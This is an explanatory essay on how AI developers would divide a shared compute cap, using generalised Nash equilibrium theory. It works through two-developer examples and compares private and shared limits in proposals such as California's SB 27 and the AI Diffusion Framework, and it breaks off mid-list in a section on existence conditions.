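# Predicting how firms divide a shared cap: generalised Nash equilibria and the regulation of AI developers

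## A limit that several firms share

A shared cap limits the total amount of a resource that several firms can use, so what one firm takes is unavailable to the rest. Such limits are common outside AI. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007), a survey of the mathematics, gives the examples of communication links, electrical transmission lines and limits on the total pollution in an area. *NashOpt* (Bemporad, 2025) adds traffic on the same roads and wireless systems on the same bandwidth. For AI developers, the resource could be compute, meaning the processing power that trains and runs their models, or the amount of deployment that a regulator will tolerate at one time.

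A private limit, by contrast, applies to one firm and does not depend on what the others do. A rule on AI developers can set either kind of limit, depending on its wording. "No developer may use more than 60 units" sets a private limit for each developer, while "developers may not use more than 100 units between them" sets a shared cap.

A regulator that sets a separate limit for each firm knows in advance the most that each can use. If the firms share a cap instead, the regulator knows only the most they can use in total, and has to predict how they will divide it when each pursues its own interest. The usual tool for such predictions is game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

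### Why the division matters

Write C for the cap and x_i for the amount that firm i takes. The regulator picks C, the firms pick their amounts, and the rule is

x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n ≤ C.

Firms can divide a shared cap in ways that produce very different industries. Two developers who share a cap of 100 units might split it 50 to 50, or 90 to 10, which would make the industry more concentrated with the same total. If the regulator cared only about the total, and the firms together wanted more than the cap C, there would be little to forecast, because the total would be C.

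The uneven split is more concentrated. The sum of squared shares, a common measure of concentration, is 0.82 for the uneven split and 0.50 for the even one. The uneven split also lets the leading developer move faster. If the resource is training compute, that developer can put 90 units into its largest model instead of 50, and a regulator who set the cap to slow the most advanced systems may care more about this figure than about the total. The smaller firm may not cover its fixed costs on 10 units, and if it closes or sells itself to the larger one, one fewer firm will share next year's cap. These concerns may conflict, since an even split holds back the leader but could leave two developers near the frontier to supervise instead of one.

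Boucekkine, Krawczyk and Vallée (2008), in *Towards an understanding of tradeoffs between regional wealth…*, modelled a precedent from pollution control, a single Belgian emissions cap that covers both Flanders and Wallonia. Around 2000, Flanders produced 57% of the country's gross value added with 61% of its energy, and Wallonia 24% with 33%. Value added per barrel of oil equivalent was about €773 in Flanders and €588 in Wallonia. Shifting energy use towards Flanders might therefore have raised national revenue under an unchanged cap, at Wallonia's expense. Boucekkine and colleagues call the split "always a contentious issue" where regional industries differ, and they doubt that a planner could simply enforce the efficient one. Unlike regions, AI developers can go bankrupt or buy one another, which if anything gives their regulator more reason to care how the cap is divided.

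### Two developers and a cap of 100

To predict the division one has to say what the firms want. A firm's payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that firm: u_i(x_1, …, x_n) for firm i, with higher numbers better. Take two developers, A and B, with payoffs

u_A = −(x_A − 100)² and u_B = −(x_B − 50)².

Developer A wants 100 units and developer B wants 50. Each has a payoff of zero when it gets exactly that, and otherwise loses the square of the difference. With 60 units A is 40 short, and its payoff is −1,600. With 40 units B is 10 short, and its payoff is −100. (The minus signs don't mean that anybody is losing money; only the comparison between one outcome and another matters.)

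This example scales up one from Facchinei and Kanzow, in which two players want 1 and ½ under a joint limit of 1. Their players minimise the squared distance from the amount they want, whereas A and B maximise a payoff. Neither developer's amount appears in the other's payoff, so the two firms affect each other only through the cap. Real developers also compete for customers and staff, but leaving that out makes the cap's own effect easier to see.

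Both payoffs are concave, which means that each further unit adds no more than the unit before. The first unit raises A's payoff by 199, the sixty-first by 79 and the hundredth by 1. In symbols, for any two amounts y and z and any fraction t between 0 and 1,

u(ty + (1 − t)z) ≥ t·u(y) + (1 − t)·u(z),

so a blend of two amounts is worth at least the same blend of their payoffs. Much of the theory depends on this assumption. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, used it to define the class of games in the title, in which every player's constraints, as well as every player's payoff, may depend on what all the others do. Concavity does exclude some plausible cases, such as a training run that is worthless below a certain size and very valuable above it.

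Without a cap, A takes 100 units and B takes 50, for a total of 150. A cap of 100 on the total therefore binds, meaning that at least one firm must take less than it otherwise would.

### Best responses and the ordinary Nash equilibrium

A best response is the choice that gives a firm its highest payoff, given the choices of the others. Firm i's best response is the x_i that maximises u_i(x_i, x_−i), where x_−i is the choices of all the other firms. Under the cap of 100, A's best response is 60 units if B takes 40, and 90 if B takes 10.

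When every player's choice is a best response to the rest, nobody can gain by changing course alone. This is the idea that Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, made the foundation of a theory of players who act "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". A set of choices e is a Nash equilibrium if, for every firm i,

u_i(e_i, e_−i) ≥ u_i(x_i, e_−i) for every x_i in S_i,

where S_i is the set of options open to firm i.

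Private limits fit this definition. Suppose that the regulator allows developer A at most 60 units and developer B at most 40. A can choose anything from 0 to 60 whatever B does, and B can choose anything from 0 to 40 whatever A does. Both firms want more than they are allowed, so each uses its full limit. The only equilibrium is therefore 60 for A and 40 for B, a division that the regulator in effect chose when it set the limits.

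A shared cap does not fit Nash's definition, which takes each player's set of options, S_i, as fixed before anyone chooses. Arrow and Debreu (1954) pointed out this restriction in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*. They had to drop it because a consumer can buy only what current prices and income allow, and other people's decisions determine the prices and possibly part of the income. They used the term "abstract economy" for a system in which one agent's action affects both the options open to other agents and their payoffs.

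Under a shared cap the options of firm i run from 0 to whatever the others have left:

X_i(x_−i) = [0, C − (the sum of the others' amounts)].

Braouezec and Kiani (2022), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, write a country's options under an international emissions ceiling in the same way. If A's amount is plotted on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, private limits of 60 and 40 allow every point in a rectangle, and B's maximum is 40 whatever A does. A shared cap of 100 allows the points in a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100), so any increase in A's amount lowers B's maximum by the same amount. If the other firms' total exceeds C, firm i has no permissible option, not even zero. Braouezec and Kiani point out that this cannot happen in an ordinary game.

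Some theorists concluded that this model is not a game. Facchinei and Kanzow quote the economist Tatsuro Ichiishi, who argued in 1983 that each player must know the others' choices to know its own options, while the others must first know its choice. If A chooses 100 units and B chooses 50 at the same time, together they break the rule, and the theory doesn't cover what happens next. Facchinei and Kanzow think this view is too narrow. They reply that the model still has explanatory power, that people can use it to design rules and taxes, and that one can imagine mechanisms that keep competing players within the constraint.

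Ichiishi's point seems right about a single simultaneous move. It has less force if the equilibrium is a division that the firms would keep once they had reached it. But then a regulator has to supply some mechanism for reaching that division, such as a public register where firms claim units until none remain, or several rounds of provisional plans. The choice of mechanism will probably favour some firms over others. For example, a register that serves firms in order of arrival favours whoever files first.

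The regulator could let each firm choose any amount and fine both of them 10,000 payoff points whenever the total exceeds 100. Each firm's options would then be fixed, so Nash's definition would apply, but how much A can sensibly use would still depend on what B does. If B uses 40 units, A can lawfully take 60 for a payoff of −1,600, or take its full 100, be fined and end at −10,000, so it takes 60. The fine therefore doesn't help the regulator predict what B will do.

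### The value of one more unit

How hard a firm will press for a larger share of the cap depends on how much it values having more of the resource. Economists call this value the shadow price. Mathematically, it is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra variable, usually written λ, attached to a constraint. Osborne's tutorial *Optimization with an equality constraint* gives a very simple example, maximising x² subject to x = c. The best attainable value is c², which grows at the rate 2c as the limit c rises, and the multiplier is also 2c.

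For developer A, held to a limit of c units below 100, the calculation starts from

L = −(x_A − 100)² − λ_A(x_A − c).

Setting the derivative with respect to x_A to zero, with x_A = c, gives a shadow price of λ_A = 2(100 − c). At a limit of 60 units, A's shadow price is 80. This is the rate of gain exactly at the limit. The sixty-first unit would add slightly less, 79 points, because the rate falls over the course of the unit. The same steps give developer B a shadow price of 2(50 − 40) = 20 at a limit of 40 units. A firm whose limit is above the amount it wants has a shadow price of zero, because it would not use the extra room.

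A values B's last unit four times as much as B does, which justifies giving A the unit only if a point of payoff means the same thing for both firms, as it would if the payoffs were dollars of profit. The Belgian figures have a related weakness, because €773 and €588 per barrel are averages over all the energy that each region uses, whereas the gain from moving one barrel depends on what the last barrel is worth in each region.

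Under private limits, the regulator fixes c for each firm, which determines the shadow prices. Under a shared cap, c is whatever part of the cap the other firm leaves unused, so each firm's shadow price depends on the other's choice.

### The regulator moves first

The regulator is also a player, but it moves first. It announces the cap C, and the firms make their choices after observing it. Economists call this a leader-follower game, or a Stackelberg game after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described one in 1934 in which the leader was a firm. The regulator has to work out how the firms would respond to each cap it might set, then pick the cap whose consequences it likes best. It also has to be able to stick to its choice, because firms that expect it to raise the cap as soon as they complain will respond to the higher cap they expect instead of the one it announced.

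Let J(C, x) be the regulator's loss when the cap is C and the firms' amounts are x, and let E(C) be the set of equilibria among the firms under that cap. The regulator's problem is then to

minimise J(C, x), subject to x being in E(C).

Chaipunya, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025) set out the general problem in this form in *KKT Reformulations for Single Leader and Multi-Follower Games*. In their basic version, each follower's options depend on the leader's decision but not on the other followers, which covers private limits. They treat followers with shared constraints separately. *Computing Algorithm for an Equilibrium of the Generalized Stackelberg Game* (2023) starts with the regulator's structure, in which the followers face joint constraints once the leader has decided.

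If E(C) contained exactly one division for every C, the regulator would have a laborious but clear way to compare caps of 90, 100 and 110, which is to calculate its loss at each. Whether it can do this for developers A and B depends largely on what E(100) contains.

### Who gives way

The two developers want 150 units in total, but the cap is 100, so they must give up 50 between them. If A gives up all 50, each developer gets 50 units, which is all B wanted. If B gives up all 50, A gets the full 100 and B gets nothing.

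| Units for A | Units for B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | −400 | −900 |
| 60 | 40 | −1,600 | −100 |
| 50 | 50 | −2,500 | 0 |

Each row uses the whole cap, and no move from one row to another helps one developer without hurting the other. Developer A could argue that it needs more, and B that half is a reasonable share. The cap gives no reason to prefer either argument, and the equilibrium condition helps little, because Facchinei and Kanzow find infinitely many equilibria in their version of the example. If a regulator's loss is the number of units held by whichever developer has more, that loss could be anything from 50 to 100 under a cap of 100.

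## Which rules on AI developers create a shared limit

A regulator has to predict how developers A and B will split 100 units only if its rule makes them share those units. Most limits that lawmakers and researchers have drafted for AI developers apply to each developer separately. A few apply to several developers jointly, and some of the separate limits would become shared if the regulator slightly changed how it administers them.

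A rule creates a shared limit if one firm's use reduces what another may use. For example, if developer B doubles its compute and everything about developer A stays fixed, the limit is shared if A's lawful maximum falls. The test doesn't consider what A wants to do, since B's expansion might take customers from A, or push A to train a larger model, and A's lawful maximum could still stay the same.

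### Limits on each developer

The most prominent current proposal is California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026. It is still a bill, and its text could change a good deal before a vote. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027.

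*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would let a "very large frontier developer" use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier AI research and development (R&D), which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The term covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on such work in the past 12 months, including staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving labs, but he didn't name them.

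The cap would start on 1 April 2027, though the bill leaves the percentage blank. The bill would also impose a waiting period, of unspecified length, after each change to a frontier model's weights. During that period the developer could train and test the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research.

Write K_i for developer i's total compute, r_i for the part that goes to frontier R&D, and s for the percentage. The cap is then

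r_i ≤ s·K_i.

This limit is private because it doesn't depend on any other developer's figures. If s were 15%, a developer with 400 units in total could put up to 60 into research whether its rival used 6 or 600. The waiting period is also private, since it runs from the date of the developer's own model.

However, a developer can raise its own limit by expanding. If it grows from 400 units to 600, it can use 90 for research instead of 60. SB 27 would restrict the share of compute that goes to research, but the amount could still grow with the industry. It would also let developers with many customers use more compute for research, because serving those customers adds to K_i. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill and expects it to slow progress seriously, but reports that Roon, an OpenAI employee, supports other parts of it and worries about fractional caps.

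Lifland and colleagues also support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, which gives their criticisms more weight. Their largest worry is the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The cap and the waiting period cover only models above it, so a developer could do its research with smaller ones, and algorithms are improving fast enough that a new small model can probably beat a large one several months old. Developers could also game the measurement, because the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. A developer could pick the method, and the assignment of work to chips, that makes its research share look smallest. Developers with a wider mix of chips could do this more easily.

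Independent verification of the compute reports would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and until then the regulator would have no power to audit. The bill might also let large developers outsource AI research to startups, which could use a large developer's models with no waiting period and without using up any of that developer's cap. The large developer might then get the results. The fines, up to the greater of $1 million and an unspecified percentage of global revenue per violation per day, may be too small to deter any of this.

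These weaknesses make SB 27 a poor guide to how much research developers would do. But they don't make its limit shared, because a developer that hides 20 units of research from the regulator doesn't change its rival's allowance.

The AI Futures Project, the research group where Lifland works, has published two similar schemes. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested that each company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research done in the open. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including research into more capable models. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed capping capabilities research directly, at 15% of a company's compute. Their illustrative company spends 64% on it, so the cap would cut that research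 by about three-quarters. They estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI in a runaway process, by about a year if it began in January 2027. They call the estimate rough and say they lack confidence in the proposal's details. Both schemes set private limits of the same form as SB 27's cap.

The August proposal also contains a rule that is harder to classify. It suggests eventually replacing compute limits with a requirement that companies stay below 1% existential risk per month, as estimated by outside assessors. If the limit applied to each company, it would be private, and five companies could together create a risk of nearly 5% a month. If it applied to the whole industry, it would be a shared cap, and one company's reckless training run would leave the others no room under the cap. The proposal's remark that safer algorithms would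 reduce "each of their risk levels" suggests a limit on each company.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft international treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of SB 27's threshold, and set a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. These limits apply to each run separately, so a company that completes one run at the maximum may start another, and so may its competitors. This makes the limits private in an even stronger sense than a percentage cap. The treaty needs other provisions, such as bans on certain research and the monitoring of chips, to restrain the total amount of training.

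### Limits that several firms draw on

The clearest shared limit that a government has written for AI is the country cap in the US AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. In each country in the middle tier, which included most of the world, buyers could together import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced graphics processors (GPUs) through 2027. If one data-centre company in such a country had bought 30,000, the others would have had about 20,000 left to share.

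The cap did not bind every buyer in a country. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 GPUs needed no licence and did not count against it, so a university buying a few hundred could have ignored what others bought. Large buyers could also leave the common allowance by becoming Verified End Users, a status that came with security conditions. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes this as a way to pull emerging AI hubs towards US standards. Cloud providers, for instance, had to submit a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres. A company with the national version had its own allowance of up to 320,000 GPUs in a country over two years. One with the universal version could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI capacity in any one middle-tier country. Both limits are private, and the 7% rule has the same percentage form as SB 27's.

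One framework therefore put a small buyer under no effective limit, a trusted cloud company under a private one, and an ordinary large buyer under a shared one. The shared limit was presumably meant to be the least comfortable, since that gave buyers a reason to seek trusted status. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, so the framework cannot show how buyers would have divided a country's 50,000 GPUs.

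Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also contains joint limits, on a far larger scale. In this scenario, which the project describes as a recommendation, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan's critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* sets out its worldwide caps on compute for inference (running finished models), measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At most 100,000 H100-equivalents could serve consumers under a guarantee that nobody stores their prompts, 100 million under a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion with no such guarantee.

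These are worldwide totals, so a company that fills more of the first cap leaves less for the rest. That cap is also a millionth the size of the largest, and companies with customers who value privacy might compete hard for it. Governments could prevent this by dividing each total into national quotas and then into company quotas, at which point every company would have a private limit again. The critic's main complaint is that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements between governments over what to permit. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and that countries would have to muddle through case by case, though the authors would accept a better arrangement if somebody designed one. The division of the worldwide totals would presumably fall to the same muddling through. (The plan also raises possible cap-and-trade for consumer chips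 if their production heads towards twice current levels, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes.)

A national allowance for the whole industry would be simpler than either. A regulator would cap the total compute of all the country's large developers and leave them to divide it. The two-developer example uses this rule, and the rest of the theory takes it as the standard case.

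Some shared limits come from physics and construction schedules instead of law. AEP Ohio, an electricity utility, stopped signing up new data centres in central Ohio in 2023 because its transmission lines could not carry all the load that applicants wanted. Requests later reached about 30 gigawatts. In July 2025 the state's utilities commission approved terms under which large new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they ask for, whether they use it or not. Requests fell to about 13 gigawatts. A megawatt that one data centre reserves on a full line is unavailable to the next, so this limit passes the test. The fall suggests that many applicants had asked for more power than they were prepared to pay for, so forecasts based on requests may be unreliable.

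A physical limit avoids the difficulty that Ichiishi raised about firms that together choose more than the cap allows, because the utility does not connect them both. Physical limits can also link developers whose legal limits are private. Suppose SB 27's percentage were 15% and chipmakers could supply 1,000 units of compute to the whole industry. The developers could then do at most 150 units of frontier research between them, and each unit of compute that B bought would leave one fewer for A to buy, reducing A's possible research by 0.15 units. The regulator would have to forecast who gets the chips before it could forecast who does the research, even though its rule limits each firm without reference to its rivals.

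| Rule or limit | What it limits | Status in December 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 27 | Percentage of each very large developer's compute for frontier R&D | Bill; percentage blank | Private |
| AI Futures minimums | At least 70% of each company's compute for customers, 25% for open safety research | Proposal, August 2026 | Private |
| Larsen and Dean's cap | 15% of each company's compute for capabilities research | Proposal, November 2026 | Private |
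| MIRI researchers' draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP per training run | Draft, November 2025 | Private |
| AI Diffusion Framework, country cap | About 50,000 GPUs per middle-tier country | Rescinded | Shared by large buyers without trusted status |
| AI 2040's Plan A | Worldwide inference compute, by level of privacy | Proposal, 2026 | Shared |
| Central Ohio's grid | Power for new data centres | In force | Shared |

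### What private limits leave to predict

Private limits leave an ordinary Nash game, but the developers can still affect each other a great deal through their payoffs. Suppose that developer B mainly wants to stay within reach of developer A, so that it wants 20 units plus 0.3 of a unit for each unit that A uses:

u_B = −(x_B − 20 − 0.3x_A)².

In the original example, B wants 50 units if A uses 100. Suppose the regulator sets a private limit of 60 units on each developer. A still wants 100, so it uses its full 60. B then wants 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 units, so its own limit has no effect. The limit on A has therefore cut B's use by 12 units. If the regulator raised A's limit to 80, B's use would rise to 44.

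A forecaster who looked only at the two limits would expect a total of 120 units, but the equilibrium total is 98. A regulator who sets private limits therefore has to learn something about how developers react to one another. Larsen and Dean's hope that a company that verifiably slows down could start a "race to the top" also depends on such reactions. With these two payoffs, every pair of private limits gives exactly one equilibrium. (Other payoffs can produce several equilibria even in an ordinary game, for example if each developer wants to train a huge model only if the other does.) Under a shared cap of 100, the regulator would also have to estimate B's reaction to A, and would still not know which developer would cut back.

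### How a private limit becomes shared

If developers can transfer their allowances, private limits become a shared cap. Give A an allowance of 60 units and B one of 40, and let B pass t units to A. The two limits are then

x_A ≤ 60 + t and x_B ≤ 40 − t.

Adding the two limits gives x_A + x_B ≤ 100, whatever t is. The regulator still controls the total, but the developers now decide how to divide it, and the original caps of 60 and 40 determine only which developer must ask the other for more allowance. The obvious way to transfer allowance is to sell permits, but developers could find others. If A commissioned research from B, and the rule counted that work against B's cap, A would be using part of B's allowance. Lifland and colleagues worry about outsourcing to startups, which have no cap, so that work would add to the total instead of using another developer's allowance.

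A merger can have the same effect as a transfer. Under a 15% cap, a developer with 400 units of compute may use 60 for research, and one with 600 may use 90. If they merge, the new company may use 150 and can give all of it to one research team. The largest project the rule permits then grows by two-thirds, from 90 units to 150, without any developer breaking the rule or trading anything.

The regulator can also turn private limits into a shared one by itself, if it keeps adjusting them to hit an industry total. Suppose that it wants total research to stay at T units and applies one percentage to everybody. It must then set s = T/(K_A + K_B), which gives A a research limit of

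T × K_A/(K_A + K_B).

A's limit now depends on B's compute. If the target is 150 units, and A has 400 units of total compute and B has 600, the percentage is 15% and the research limits are 60 and 90. If B expands to 1,100 units, the regulator has to lower the percentage to 10% to keep the total at 150. A's limit then falls by a third, to 40, even though A has changed nothing, while B's rises to 110.

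The formula settles the division once every developer's total compute is known, which a bare cap of 150 would not. Developers then compete over total compute instead. Each has a reason to expand, both to do more research and to keep its percentage of a fixed amount from shrinking, so a regulator trying to slow the industry down might encourage the construction of data centres.

California's SB 27 could create a shared limit. Focal News reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both of the bill's limits every quarter and could impose others from July 2027. If the office judged each developer by its own conduct, the limits would stay private. If it adjusted them to meet an industry total, they would be private within each quarter but shared across quarters, so a developer planning a year ahead would have to guess how fast its rivals would grow. But the office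 might adjust the limits too slowly to hold a total steady. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that any limits the office imposed would require regulatory findings and a review of less burdensome options.

The August proposal from the AI Futures Project could make one developer's options depend on another's choices, even without a fixed total to divide. The government would measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the minimum allocations in response. If officials set one minimum for all companies and raised it whenever the best model improved too fast, a breakthrough at B would reduce the compute that A could use for research.

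## Generalised Nash equilibrium and why it leaves many outcomes

When one developer's permitted options depend on what another does, the standard prediction is a generalised Nash equilibrium (GNE). This is a set of choices that satisfies every firm's constraints and from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. Under a shared cap C, the amounts e_1, …, e_n form a GNE if they total at most C and, for every firm i,

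u_i(e_i, e_−i) ≥ u_i(x_i, e_−i) for every x_i in X_i(e_−i),

where X_i(e_−i) runs from 0 to whatever the others leave. This is Nash's condition with X_i(e_−i) in place of his fixed set S_i.

Mathematicians usually write the same definition as a fixed point, a point that a rule sends back to itself. Let R_i(x_−i) be firm i's best responses to the other firms' amounts, and let R(x) collect the best responses of all the firms. A division e is a GNE exactly when e is in R(e). This means that each firm's current amount is one of its best permitted choices, given the amounts the other firms have.

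### The equilibria of the two-developer example

Developer A wants 100 units, so under a cap of 100 its best response is to take everything that B leaves:

R_A(x_B) = 100 − x_B.

Developer B wants only 50, so its best response is

R_B(x_A) = 50 if x_A is at most 50, and 100 − x_A if x_A is more than 50.

A's best response requires the two amounts to add up to 100. B's requires, in addition, that B hold no more than 50. The equilibria are therefore all the divisions

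(x_A, 100 − x_A), with x_A anywhere from 50 to 100.

Facchinei and Kanzow get the same set on their scale, where the first player's amount runs from ½ to 1.

When A has 60 units and B has 40, neither developer can expand, because no units are left, and neither wants to shrink, because each has less than it wants. The same is true at 51 and 49, or at 99 and 1. This stops being true when A has fewer than 50 units. At 40 and 60, for example, B has ten more units than it wants, so it would give them up and A would take them.

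An equilibrium may not give units to the firms that value them most. When A has 80 units and B has 20, A's shadow price is 40 and B's is 60, so B would gain more from another unit than A would lose by giving one up. But B cannot take a unit from A, and A's payoff would fall if it released one. If payoffs were in dollars, both could gain from a sale, but a GNE requires only that neither firm can gain by changing its own choice alone.

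The range of equilibria depends on how tight the cap is. For a cap C of up to 150, A's amount can be anything from the larger of 0 and C − 50 to the smaller of C and 100.

| Cap | A's smallest equilibrium amount | A's largest equilibrium amount | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 140 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 120 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 80 | 30 | 80 | 50 |
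| 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the cap barely binds, the range of possible equilibrium divisions is narrow. Each unit that the regulator takes off the cap between 150 and 100 widens that range by one unit, so tightening the cap from 140 to 100 makes the range five times as wide, from 10 units to 50.

### Why uniqueness is rare

The multiplicity becomes easier to understand from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard tests for the best choice under an inequality constraint. Leaving aside the rule that amounts can't be negative, firm i's conditions are

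∂u_i/∂x_i = λ_i, λ_i ≥ 0, and λ_i × (C − x_1 − … − x_n) = 0,

together with the cap itself. The last condition makes a firm's shadow price zero whenever the cap has room to spare. Each firm solves its own problem, so each has its own λ_i, even though they all face the same cap. Facchinei and Kanzow show that every GNE satisfies these conditions if the constraints are well behaved, and that with concave payoffs and a convex constraint any solution of the conditions is a GNE.

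For the two developers at a binding cap of 100, the conditions come down to

2(100 − x_A) = λ_A, 2(50 − x_B) = λ_B, and x_A + x_B = 100.

These are three equations in four unknowns, so one unknown is free. As A's amount rises from 50 to 100, A's shadow price falls from 100 to 0 and B's rises from 0 to 100. A's amount can't go outside this range because one of the shadow prices would become negative.

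Private limits of 60 and 40 would replace the single cap equation with two, x_A = 60 and x_B = 40, giving four equations for the four unknowns. With n firms, a shared cap gives n + 1 equations in 2n unknowns, so n − 1 unknowns remain free. With five developers, four unknowns would remain undetermined even after the regulator had used every condition it knew.

Facchinei and Kanzow report a general version of this result. Suppose the constraints are convex and independent of one another, every binding constraint has a positive shadow price for every player, and at least one constraint binds two players at once. Then every equilibrium has others arbitrarily close to it. They remark that it is hard to imagine a better-behaved problem. Even a regulator that knew both developers' payoffs exactly would therefore still face the whole range from 50 to 100. Setting λ_A equal to λ_B would supply the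 missing equation and pick out one division, the variational equilibrium, but nothing in the firms' separate problems makes the two equal.

A third way to write the definition, as a quasi-variational inequality, puts all the firms' conditions into one line. Let F(x) list each firm's marginal payoff with its sign reversed, and let X(e) be the combinations that the firms could reach if each chose from its own options at e. Then, with concave payoffs, e is a GNE if e is in X(e) and

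F(e) · (y − e) ≥ 0 for every y in X(e).

At 60 and 40, X(e) is the rectangle in which A has 0 to 60 units and B has 0 to 40, and F(e) is (−80, −20). Both entries of F(e) are negative, and every point in the rectangle gives each developer the same amount or less, so the product can't be negative and the split passes the test. At 70 and 30, the rectangle is 70 by 30. Each GNE under the shared cap is therefore the ordinary Nash equilibrium that would follow if the regulator had set each developer's private limit at its amount in that GNE.

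This form shows why a shared cap is harder to analyse. When each firm has a private limit, the rectangle is fixed and the problem is an ordinary variational inequality, for which mathematicians have good solution methods and know conditions that guarantee a unique solution. Under a shared cap, the rectangle depends on the solution itself, and Facchinei and Kanzow say the theory for that case is far less advanced.

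### When the firms also affect each other's payoffs

Developers A and B affect each other only through the cap, so one might suspect that the continuum of equilibria comes from this simplification. An example in Nabetani, Tseng and Fukushima (2011), *Parametrized Variational Inequality Approaches to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Shared Constraints*, suggests otherwise. Two players choose amounts that can't be negative and can't total more than 1. Player 1 minimises the cost

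x_1² − x_1x_2 − x_1,

and player 2 minimises

x_2² − ½x_1x_2 − 2x_2.

Without the cap, player 1's best amount is ½ + ½x_2 and player 2's is 1 + ¼x_1. Each wants to use more when the other uses more, as rival developers might. They would settle at 8/7 and 9/7, a total of almost two and a half times the cap.

The marginal costs in this example have a property that normally guarantees a single equilibrium. They are

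F(x) = (2x_1 − x_2 − 1, 2x_2 − ½x_1 − 2),

and F is strongly monotone, meaning that for some positive number α and any two points x and y,

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ α‖x − y‖².

Strong monotonicity roughly means that each player's own amount affects its marginal cost more than the rival's amount does. Here the strong monotonicity constant α can be as large as 1.25. If the players had private limits instead of a shared cap, strong monotonicity would leave exactly one equilibrium.

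Under the shared cap, every division (t, 1 − t) with t from 0 to ⅔ is an equilibrium, so player 1 could end up with anything from nothing to two-thirds of the resource. When player 2 has 1 − t, player 1 wants 1 − t/2, which is at least t as long as t is no more than ⅔. Player 2 wants 1 + t/4, which is never less than it has.

Interaction between the developers can still narrow the range of equilibria. The version of developer B that wants 20 units plus 0.3 of a unit for each unit A uses is one example. Under a shared cap of 100, B is content to hold the remaining 100 − x_A units only if they don't exceed 20 + 0.3x_A, so A must have at least about 61.5 units. A's share in equilibrium then runs from about 61.5 to 100 units, instead of from 50 to 100. This would be useful for a regulator to know, but it still leaves a wide range of possible divisions.

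Nabetani and colleagues think the assumptions needed for a unique GNE are too restrictive to expect in most applications. They recommend looking for equilibria spread widely over the set to show what could happen. Their method attaches a notional price to the capped resource, possibly a different one for each player, solves the resulting ordinary variational inequality, and repeats this for many prices. In the two-developer example, a price of 60 points a unit for A and nothing for B gives 60 and 40, while a price of 100 for A gives 50 and 50. Some prices don't produce a GNE and have to be discarded. In the Nabetani example, a price of 1 for both players fails because it gives 2/7 and 4/7, which leaves a seventh of the resource unused. The method can map the possible divisions, but it doesn't give their probabilities.

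### How the concept developed

Gérard Debreu introduced the GNE in 1952, calling it a "social equilibrium". Facchinei and Kanzow describe that paper as mathematical preparation for the general model of a market economy that Arrow and Debreu published two years later. In the 1954 model, every firm and household is a player, and a fictitious player sets the prices. This player's payoff is the value of excess demand at current prices, so it gains by raising the price of any good that is in excess demand.

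Arrow and Debreu asked whether the equations of a competitive economy have a solution. They say that they do not investigate whether the competitive equilibrium is unique or stable. A regulator with a shared cap needs to know more than whether an equilibrium exists.

In 1965 Rosen brought the theory closer to a regulator's problem by studying players who all face the same constraint. Until about 1990, almost all the researchers working on the subject were economists and game theorists. In 1993 Stephen Robinson used GNEs in models of combat, and around the same time engineers began using them to design structures. Operations researchers took up the subject in the mid-1990s, and researchers applied it to electricity, telecommunications and other markets that governments were opening to competition. The subject acquired several names, among them "coupled constraint equilibrium" and "equilibrium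 programming".

Some of the newer uses involve no prediction. In their survey, Facchinei and Kanzow describe home internet lines that run through one telephone cable and interfere with each other. Engineers treat each line as a player that wants to use as little power as possible while reaching a target speed, calculate an equilibrium, and then impose it. "No one is really playing a game," they write. If such a problem has several equilibria, the engineer can choose one, but a regulator that sets a shared cap and leaves the firms to divide it can't.

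### When an equilibrium exists

Existence is much easier to establish than uniqueness. The lemma in Arrow and Debreu, a special case of Debreu's 1952 theorem, guarantees an equilibrium under these conditions:

- Each player's full set of actions is convex, closed and bounded.
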